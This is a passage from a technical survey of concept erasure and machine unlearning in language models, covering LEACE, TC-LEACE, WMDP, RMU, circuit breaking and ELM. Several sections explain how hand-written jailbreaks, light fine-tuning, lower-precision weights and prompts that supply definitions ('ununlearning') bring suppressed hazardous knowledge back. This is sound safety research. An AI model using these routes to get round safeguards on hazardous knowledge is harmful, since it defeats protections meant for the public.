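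The paper also applied LEACE at every layer of language models, a procedure it calls *concept scrubbing*. This has to be done in layer order, because editing one layer changes the input to all later ones. The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models released in 2023. For the smallest LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. An earlier linear method raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90), so it must have removed much more than part-of-speech information. Part of speech is a very broad concept, and the paper leaves open whether scrubbing would work as well for narrow ones, or whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

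### Decisions with more than two outcomes

For a yes-or-no decision, the worst a linear model can do with guarded vectors is place a cut-off badly. With several outcomes, much more can leak. Suppose a company sorts applicants into four kinds of job, using vectors with two entries. The men's vectors lie in the top right and bottom left quadrants of the plane, the women's in the other two, and all four clusters are equally large and equally far from the centre. Both groups have the same mean, so the vectors linearly guard gender. A four-way classifier computes four linear scores and picks the highest. Because picking the highest is a nonlinear step, the classifier can tell the quadrants apart, and the quadrant reveals gender.

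Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this works for any data in which gender is constant within each region that such scores can define. To test for the leak in the biographies, they erased gender with R-LACE, a linear method that trains a projection against a gender classifier. They then searched for labels that would reveal gender when a linear classifier assigned them, and four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. A classifier that isn't built to reveal gender may leak less. In their tests with pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to tell the two professions apart did leak far less.

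Earlier work had assumed that no linear layer applied to guarded vectors could bring the attribute back, including the layer a language model uses to pick its next word. The assumption fails for that layer, where it would have been most useful, because the layer chooses among tens of thousands of outcomes.

### Erasure against every predictor

A stronger guarantee would be that no predictor of any kind can recover the attribute, which means zero mutual information between the edited vector and $Z$. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can achieve this in general without wrecking the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Erasing an attribute presumably requires finding it first, and in the worst case $X$ could contain $Z$ in encrypted form.

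When the distribution of the vectors is known, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how much information about $X$ can survive *perfect erasure*, the condition $I(r(X); Z) = 0$. The limit is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. Identifying one of the four vectors in the table above takes two bits. Knowing $Z$ leaves two candidates, which take one bit to tell apart, so a perfect eraser can preserve at most one bit. The eraser that keeps only the sign of $X_2$ reaches this limit. It merges 3 with 1 and $-3$ with $-1$, and its output carries no information about $Z$.

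An eraser of this type pairs each vector in one group with an equally common vector in the other. The pairing works when the vectors in the two groups have the same list of frequencies. When they don't, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser must assign some vectors at random and will preserve less than the limit. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible vectors, none of which occurs in both groups. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues defend the assumption of finiteness with the example of word embeddings, since a language has a finite number of words. That assumption fits CVs less well, because almost every CV is new and the company would have to estimate the frequencies from a sample.

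In tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE preserved most of the information, but a nonlinear classifier could still detect the concept. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The paired eraser hid the concept completely and, when the groups had matching distributions, preserved as much information as the theory allows.

Two later papers pursue the same aim for real embeddings. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) first tested older methods with strong nonlinear probes on the biographies and on tweets in which dialect was a proxy for race. Even the best older method left probe accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a statistic that reaches zero only when the vector and the attribute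 are fully independent. It lowered probe accuracy to about chance but also made profession predictions less accurate.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that loses less of the other information in the vectors than Obliviator does. On BERT vectors, with gender accuracy at about 56%, which is chance for this dataset, Obliviator retained a profession accuracy of 56%, or 61% if it could use the profession labels during erasure. The new method retained 74% without those labels.

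Their method compresses each vector into a code and trains a decoder to rebuild the vector from both the code and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty removes any gender information that remains. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector exactly and the code is independent of gender, then no predictor can predict gender from the code, and no other gender-free code preserves more information. In the example, the sign of $X_2$ is such a code, since together with $Z$ it identifies all four vectors.

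The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, an assumption Simai and colleagues call idealised. It also does not guarantee that training on a finite sample will meet the two conditions. The theorem therefore describes a target, and the evidence that real vectors come close to it is that probes failed to detect gender in them.

How much other information a full erasure removes seems to depend on the model that produced the vectors. Akbari and colleagues found that with embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and with access to the profession labels, they could erase gender completely with only a mild loss in profession accuracy. They conclude that a large loss may reflect how one model encodes gender and profession together, rather than a link between the two in the world. In some cases, though, the two are linked in the world, and a better model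 won't remove that link.

### When the label itself predicts the attribute

All the methods so far are *global*, meaning they compare all women with all men. He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that this global target conflicts with a *task-conditional* one, which compares women and men who have the same task label $W$.

Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of people with $W = 1$ in the groups $Z = 1$ and $Z = 0$, and let $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$ measure how strongly label and attribute go together. Take a linear score that treats the groups alike once the label is fixed: its average is $g_1$ for everyone with $W = 1$ and $g_0$ for everyone with $W = 0$, whatever their gender. The averages for the two groups as a whole are then

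$$g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0) \quad\text{and}\quad g_0 + \pi_0(g_1 - g_0)$$

and they differ by $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and then the score no longer separates the qualified from the unqualified on average. A globally guarded representation that still has a linear signal about the label must therefore give different average scores to women and men with the same label.

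The problem remains even when the representation is fully independent of $Z$. He and colleagues prove the same conflict for nonlinear scores and give an example with $\beta = 0$. Let $W$ and $Z$ be independent coin flips, and let the representation be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about $Z$, but someone who also knows $W$ can use it to determine $Z$.

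To separate what the label gives away from what the vectors add, they use the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Someone who knows only the label can reach

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\beta|$$

They call this value the *imputation ceiling*. For the 200 applicants, with $|\beta| = 0.3$, it is 0.65. An attack that scores above the ceiling must be using information in the vectors beyond the label, though an attack can also use such information and still score below it.

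Their remedy is task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It computes the covariance with $Z$ separately among people with $W = 1$ and people with $W = 0$, then removes both directions in whitened coordinates. It keeps the difference between the groups that comes from the label. The same formula applies to everyone, so it can be used on a new person whose label is unknown. TC-LEACE deliberately gives up global guardedness. It is the linear counterpart of equalized odds, just as LEACE is the linear counterpart of demographic parity.

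The choice can matter a lot, as in the case of the hospital that shares chest X-rays but wants to hide chest tubes because they reveal earlier treatment. The data are 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without show a collapsed lung, so $\beta$ is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886. The table gives AUROC values for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

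| Task | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Infer the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Infer the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the release would have passed two common checks. A linear probe, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5, but the theorem guarantees that result, so it doesn't show how a probe would perform on other data. The attack on all patients scored 0.804, well below the ceiling. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker could still rank a patient with a tube above one without 77% of the time. LEACE had also made collapsed lungs with a tube harder for the linear model to detect than those without, which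 reverses the pattern in the original vectors and is the shift between groups that the proof predicts.

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear model had lost, while the leak within each diagnosis stayed the same. So in this dataset, most of the accuracy lost with LEACE came from removing information that could be inferred from the diagnosis anyway.

The second test used CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". He and colleagues took embeddings from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. After LEACE, a linear attacker who saw only new images scored between 0.54 and 0.55, slightly above chance because the edit equalises the means exactly only on the sample used to fit it. A neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Among images with the same task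 label, the attackers kept over 90% of the advantage over chance they had before erasure.

The benefit of TC-LEACE was harder to establish here. Most of the pairs are only weakly associated, and the improvement for linear models across all 85 pairs did not pass the statistical test the researchers had fixed in advance. Among the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss on comparisons between the two groups, which fits the theory. Among the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, presumably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

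The X-ray result comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes. Only 170 of the images show a tube without a collapsed lung, which is little data for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. Neither eraser stopped a neural network attacker in either test. For hospitals that expect such attackers, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis, which they don't provide, or controls outside the vectors, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

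## What it means for a model not to know something

The developer of the chat model can't check for ignorance by comparing groups of inputs, as the hiring company can for gender. Nor can anyone read a protocol for making a virus more transmissible directly from the weights, so the main evidence is what people can extract from the model. "The model doesn't know this" can therefore mean different things, depending on how hard people try and what tools they have.

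### Five degrees of ignorance

From the weakest claim to the strongest, it could mean that:

1. The model doesn't volunteer the protocol in ordinary use.
2. It doesn't give the protocol under pressure, for example when a user tries a jailbreak or asks in another language.
3. Light retraining doesn't bring the protocol back.
4. Bringing it back takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.
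5. The model can't use the protocol even when a user pastes it into the prompt.

A model can meet conditions 1 to 3 with the whole protocol still in its weights. These conditions describe degrees of *suppression*, in which something stops the model from expressing what it still holds. Condition 4 is what one would expect if the protocol were absent. Condition 5 requires more than absence, because a capable model that never saw the protocol could still follow it once a user supplied it.

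Refusal training may be enough to keep a model silent about a topic in ordinary use, as may a filter that screens prompts and answers without changing the weights. A developer can test for this silence by asking direct questions and counting the right answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that such counts measure the model's *propensity*, or tendency, to use the knowledge and miss any knowledge that remains hidden.

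Official statements set a stricter goal. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour even after extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. That combines conditions 2 and 3. Resistance to pressure is hard to test because nobody can try every jailbreak. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with their test of hazardous knowledge, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous prompts. It withstood many automated jailbreaks, but Deeb and Roger recount that prompts attackers wrote by hand still succeeded. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods, including RMU, and concluded that they tend to fail in one of two ways.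 Either emphasising a prompt's keywords revives the "forgotten" knowledge, or the method damages much else in the model.

Testing against retraining raises a different problem. If the model knows the protocol after an attacker retrains it on the protocol, it may have learned the protocol from the retraining. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using sets of independent facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event is practically no help in working out the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the missing answers and can only undo whatever keeps the model from giving them.

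Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After retraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, on facts from its original training, so most of the information had remained in the model. This held for all the methods they tested, at settings that left the model's other abilities largely intact. The methods date from 2024 or earlier, but Yoon and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which a little more fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten information.

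A model may pass a test of this kind only because it is hard to retrain, and some methods aim to make it so. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to maximise the delay before a model relearns. Under idealised assumptions about the loss, it derives an upper limit on the delay that depends on how badly the model does on the forget set and how unevenly the loss curves in different directions around the current weights. The curvature can be very uneven even when the model has lost no knowledge. A long delay could therefore mean either that the knowledge is missing or that the current weights make it hard to learn anything similar. Deeb and Roger point out more generally that a count of retraining steps means little without a baseline.

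*UNO* (2025), a paper on models that generate images, uses a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten class as its baseline. It runs the same relearning attack on the baseline and the unlearned models, then compares how often each generates the forgotten class. Every unlearned model recovered less than the baseline with handwritten digits but more with celebrity faces, so the methods had left something behind in the case of faces. Unlearning had presumably made the digit harder to learn, which doesn't mean that those models knew less about it than a model that had never seen it. That obstacle could also conceal remaining knowledge. Recovering more than the baseline is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, while recovering the same amount or less is weaker evidence that it has gone.

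### An exact criterion for absence

Deeb and Roger also say what absence would be, apart from any attack. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) Now imagine that the answer had been 1949, that the training texts had said so, and that the developer had applied the same unlearning procedure afterwards. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights in the two cases differ only by the usual chance of training. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ fully removes the fact if and only if

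$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The condition for an invariant representation has the same form, but it compares applicants. The WHO's founding date doesn't vary between prompts, so the formula for ignorance has to compare possible histories of the model instead.

The criterion explains why an attack can show that information remains in the weights but can't show that it is gone. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, and an attacker with the weights can tell which one the model learned 75% of the time. Then the weights must contain at least 0.19 of the one bit needed to identify the answer. If the attacker does no better than chance, the information may be gone, or the attacker may have used the wrong method.

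The criterion is too easy to meet on its own, because replacing all the weights with random numbers removes the founding date of the WHO along with everything else the model knows. The criterion also applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date in the Middle Ages.

### A model trained without the concept

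Triantafillou and colleagues define ignorance through a reference model, as data deletion does, but choose a different one. Let $S$ be the forget set, the examples that the developer has identified, and let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the dataset $D$ that show the concept. With the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and the unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ as before, the two tasks are:

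| Task | The result $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D)$ should be indistinguishable from |
|---|---|
| Data deletion ("untraining") | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ |
| Unlearning a concept | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$ |

"Indistinguishable" again refers to the distribution of possible weights. The (ε, δ) inequalities are one way to make the term precise, though Triantafillou and colleagues leave the choice of definition open.

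Suppose 1,000 papers in the training data describe a dangerous technique and the developer has found 20 of them. Deletion should produce the model that training without those 20 would have produced, which would probably still know the technique from the other 980. Unlearning should produce the model that would have seen none of the 1,000, although the algorithm gets only the 20 as examples. It has to generalise from them, much as a learning algorithm generalises from training examples to new cases. If the developer finds all 1,000, the two tasks become the same.

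Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between deletion and unlearning with a dataset of shapes that a model classifies without error. The forget set contains one star and two circles. After deletion, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies all other shapes correctly. The illustration assumes that a model trained without circles and stars couldn't classify them.

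Their other example is a model trained with differential privacy, which makes the distribution of weights nearly the same with or without any one record. The original weights therefore already satisfy the inequalities for deleting that record, and the developer can honour a deletion request by doing nothing. (The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, ε becomes $k$ε for $k$ records. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of 1.1 for one record and about 22,000 for a hundred, which is practically no guarantee.) But the same model may have learned the dangerous technique very well from a thousand papers without relying much on any one of them. To unlearn the technique, the developer would have to change the model a great deal.

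Methods built for deletion can therefore do badly at unlearning a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which such methods failed catastrophically when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples in a training set.

The definition avoids the problem of random weights, since the reference model has all the abilities that training on the remaining data produces. It also implies condition 4. If two procedures produce the same distribution of weights, further training will affect both alike, so teaching the technique to the unlearned model will take as long as teaching it to the reference model. In the WHO example, if $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every text that depends on the founding date, the reference model's weights can't depend on the date, and the mutual information is zero.

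Applying the definition is harder. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that often nobody can specify $S^{\text{full}}$, and that a handful of examples doesn't determine it. Twenty papers on the transmission of bird flu might be examples of one technique, of influenza research or of virology as a whole. Researchers who work with somebody else's language model usually can't see its training data, so their forget set may contain texts the model was never trained on.

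### Removing data and controlling outputs

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a related distinction between *targeted removal* of information from a model and *targeted suppression* of information in its outputs. Removal in their sense starts from the training data, and the standard for it is retraining, as in data deletion. Suppression includes both further training that steers a model away from certain answers and filters around the model. People often expect one to achieve the goal of the other.

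If a law requires a company to remove a record from its model, preventing the model from printing it may not be enough. Conversely, deleting data may not stop similar outputs. Cooper and colleagues explain why by distinguishing *observed information*, which appears in the training data, from *latent information*, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. If one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day, even though there is no text that states this and could be deleted.

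The image generation model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, and its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the set includes people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. This is a strong objection to removing a list of copyrighted images and expecting the character to disappear. It is a weaker objection to the definition by Triantafillou and colleagues, since their $S^{\text{full}}$ for "Mickey Mouse" would include those photographs.

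But someone still has to decide what $S^{\text{full}}$ includes. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would leave pictures of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes in the training data. Also removing comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would then be able to draw very little else.

Other examples show that a guarantee about a model's outputs demands more than ignorance. A model that has never seen a certain phone number may still print it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. If the match is due to chance, the model doesn't know the number. In a more serious case, a company deletes all of a patient's data, but a user then enters the patient's age, address and other details, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people. That output may violate the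 patient's privacy even though the deletion was complete.

Suppression has its own drawback because some part of the system must recognise what it is supposed to block. A filter for pictures of Spiderman, for example, must have learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole isn't ignorant of him even if the image model is.

### Knowledge that follows from other knowledge

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show how a forgotten concept can be reconstructed from what a model retains. The model has learned six basic features, which the paper calls axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Three "theorems" combine these features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped. A zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the concept of a cat and all six features remain,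 because the model needs them to represent cats and zebras. A user can therefore still ask about tigers by describing a big striped cat. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would lose the concept of a zebra.

A reference model trained without tigers still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so it can reason about big striped cats, just as the unlearned model can. The unlearned model meets the definition of invariance but doesn't do what the developer wanted.

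In real subjects, a model may well be able to derive removed facts from what it retains. Cooper and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules follow from a high school chemistry curriculum, which few developers would want to remove. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, expect that a model could rebuild security exploits from basic programming concepts. Both are arguments from examples, and neither paper measures how often models do this. A model that reasons better should be able to derive more from what it retains, so a developer who has removed a list of facts can't assume that removing the same list would be enough for the next, more capable model.

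For a single fact, one can at least ask which other statements reveal it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The definitions don't settle this. Deeb and Roger avoid the question by choosing facts that nothing else implies, which keeps the experiment clean but leaves out much of what developers worry about.

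### Knowledge without a clear boundary

Some items are easy to classify. Cooper and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as one that a developer could identify and leave out. "Synthetic biology" is harder to classify because most of it has legitimate uses. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty about bombs, asking whether the model should lack only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Developers could reasonably answer differently, and each answer produces a different $S^{\text{full}}$ and a different reference model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this kind of goal comes from a policy rather than a dataset, so someone has to write the policy first.

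Sometimes a boundary between topics can't separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, because the danger depends on who is asking. Barez and colleagues point out that a security professional needs the same details of a software flaw that an attacker wants. The model may also need them to recognise similar flaws and avoid them in the code it writes. A model has the same weights for every user, so removing the knowledge takes it away from the professional as well as the attacker. A developer who wants to serve the professional but not the attacker has to keep the knowledge and control access to it, or run two models.

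An answer that looks safe on its own can also cause harm. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule asks the model to explain one chemical reaction, which no list of dangerous facts would include.

### Abilities that no particular data teach

The concept-level definition assumes that a model learns the concept from an identifiable part of the data. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't cover cases where this assumption fails, such as an image model's ability to detect edges. Nearly every photograph contributes a little to that ability, so removing them all would leave almost no training data, and there is no natural smaller set to remove.

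Barez and colleagues rank unlearning targets by difficulty. Individual training examples are the easiest. General knowledge that is spread over many examples but still traceable to them is harder, and knowledge whose safety depends on the context is harder still. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning. Planning a cyberattack is probably one of these, since it draws on programming, knowledge of networks and the ability to pursue a long task.

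Existing tests mix questions about facts with questions about skills. To get independent facts about hazardous subjects, Deeb and Roger had to filter Li and colleagues' published questions, partly because some of them tested skills.

Some general abilities have an identifiable source in the training data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from another company's model without permission, and who must later delete them. The forget set is clear, but its effect, better mathematical reasoning, extends far beyond the copied problems. Retraining without the solutions shows how much of the improvement the developer must remove. If the retrained model reasons just as well, the developer may keep all of it. The ability to plan a cyberattack has no such source, so there is no retrained model for comparison, and conditions that refer to a model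 "that never had it" lose their meaning. The developer can only test whether anyone can get the model to plan an attack.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

Language models can pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Shumailov and colleagues argue that it undoes unlearning, and they name the effect "ununlearning". Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden questions. With a suitable text in front of the questions, the unlearned model gives about the same answers as the original:

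$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

In one example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. The model can no longer answer a request for a bomb because it doesn't know what the word means. A user then describes a substance with certain properties under another name, and the model works out the rest from the chemistry it still knows.

Better unlearning can't solve this. The best any unlearning method could achieve is a model that never saw the forbidden material, and such a model also learns from its prompt. So no definition that uses a reference model can satisfy Condition 5, unless the model is too weak to follow what the user gives it.

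Shumailov and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment. How much it matters in practice depends on how much information the user must supply. If the user must supply a complete protocol, its absence from the model still makes a difference, because the user has to find it elsewhere. The model then only helps the user understand the protocol, though that help could be considerable for a novice. If a one-line definition is enough to unlock the same answers, the user gains nearly everything from the model.

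Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering both prompts and answers to stop a model from using information that a user supplies, which is again a form of suppression. They expect filters to be imperfect, since whether a question is harmful often depends on its context. They also consider teaching the model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits. This requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and if the model recognises a forbidden recipe and refuses to help, a malicious user can infer that the recipe is worth having.

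## How hazardous knowledge is removed from a model or kept out of it

A developer can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, or keep the model from learning it during training. Editing a finished model takes far less compute, but so far it has mostly changed how the model responds to a topic and left much of the knowledge in the weights.

### The WMDP benchmark

Comparing these methods requires a public test of hazardous knowledge, but a test that asked for real weapons instructions would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about related knowledge instead. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

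The questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, and components of it. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to developing new viruses. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so a model that knows nothing about these parts should be less able to help build one. Many questions also test knowledge that has peaceful uses. One is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know.

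The experts took out 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used these to check the public questions, and found that a chat model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on both sets, before unlearning and after it. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

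### Raising the error on hazardous text

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model's error in predicting hazardous text goes up. This error can grow without limit, and nothing in the objective protects the model's other abilities. Developers therefore usually combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined objective, *gradient difference*, as

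$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights and both terms on the right are the usual error in predicting the next word. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, which pushes the first error up and the second down.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), from 2024, limits the damage by weakening the push as it takes effect. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

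$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the same update as gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the factor is also 1. With β = 1, the factor is down to 0.18 once the model finds the text ten times less likely than before, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, describe NPO as aiming for a more stable trade-off between forgetting and general ability.

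Both methods change how the model responds. Their objectives depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to certain texts, and a small change that stops the model from expressing a protocol can lower those probabilities just as effectively as making it forget the protocol.

### Scrambling the activations

When a model reads a text, each layer passes on a vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. These vectors are the model's *activations*. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024, trains the model to produce useless activations on hazardous text. At one chosen layer, let $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the activation for token $t$ in the model that RMU is changing and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$,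 with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over retain tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1, chosen once at the start, $c$ sets how long the new activations should be, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers have trouble processing. The second keeps activations on harmless text, here Wikipedia articles, close to their original values. An earlier version steered the activations in a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction, which performed just as well, after finding that the length of the vectors was what made the method effective.

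RMU reduced the accuracy of Yi-34B, a chat model with 34 billion parameters, from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test with 57 subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, but the damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology and from 84% to 46% in computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

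Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that RMU doesn't merely hide the knowledge. However, a probe reads the activations that RMU has scrambled, so it can't detect what remains in the weights, and RMU updates only three layers. Li and colleagues also write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance came back. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before offering the model to users. Changing the model's responses may be enough for that purpose.

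*Circuit breaking*, also from 2024, likewise works on activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as training small sets of additional weights, called low-rank adapters, at several layers. The training objective preserves the activations on benign text and makes those on harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones, so later steps that rely on the original direction can't detect it. Unlike RMU, it doesn't give the activations a fixed target. A variant adds *latent adversarial training*, in which an attacker perturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted answers and the model learns to withstand this.

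Circuit breaking changes how a model processes a topic by training adapters that scramble its internal representations of hazardous text. The adapters are added to the original weights, which still hold any hazardous knowledge they held before. Because the scrambling affects any hazardous text, it can also stop the model from using such text in a prompt, which removing knowledge from the weights can't do.

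### Writing like a novice

RMU has no target for what the model should write instead of a hazardous answer, and the result may be gibberish. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, takes its target from the model itself. A language model predicts different words after "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons". Call these prefixes $c_-$ and $c_+$. By Bayes' rule, comparing the two predictions shows which kind of author the model would consider more likely for a given text, so the model can serve as its own classifier. ELM's target for the next token $x_t$, given the preceding text $x_{<t}$, is

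$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})} \right)^{\eta}$$

where $P$ is the original model and η sets the strength of the change.

Suppose the next word in a protocol is either the name of a specific reagent or the vague word "something", and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After the specialist prefix the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice prefix they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the reagent gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6, or about 9% and 91% once scaled to add up to one. Gandikota and colleagues then train adapters in the early layers to reproduce such altered probabilities on hazardous text and the original model's probabilities on other text. For smaller models, they add a third term that trains the model on its own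 altered output to keep its writing fluent.

The table compares ELM with RMU on the biology questions and MMLU. The last column measures how unlikely the model's answers on hazardous topics are according to a second language model, so lower values mean more fluent text.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | Strangeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
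| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

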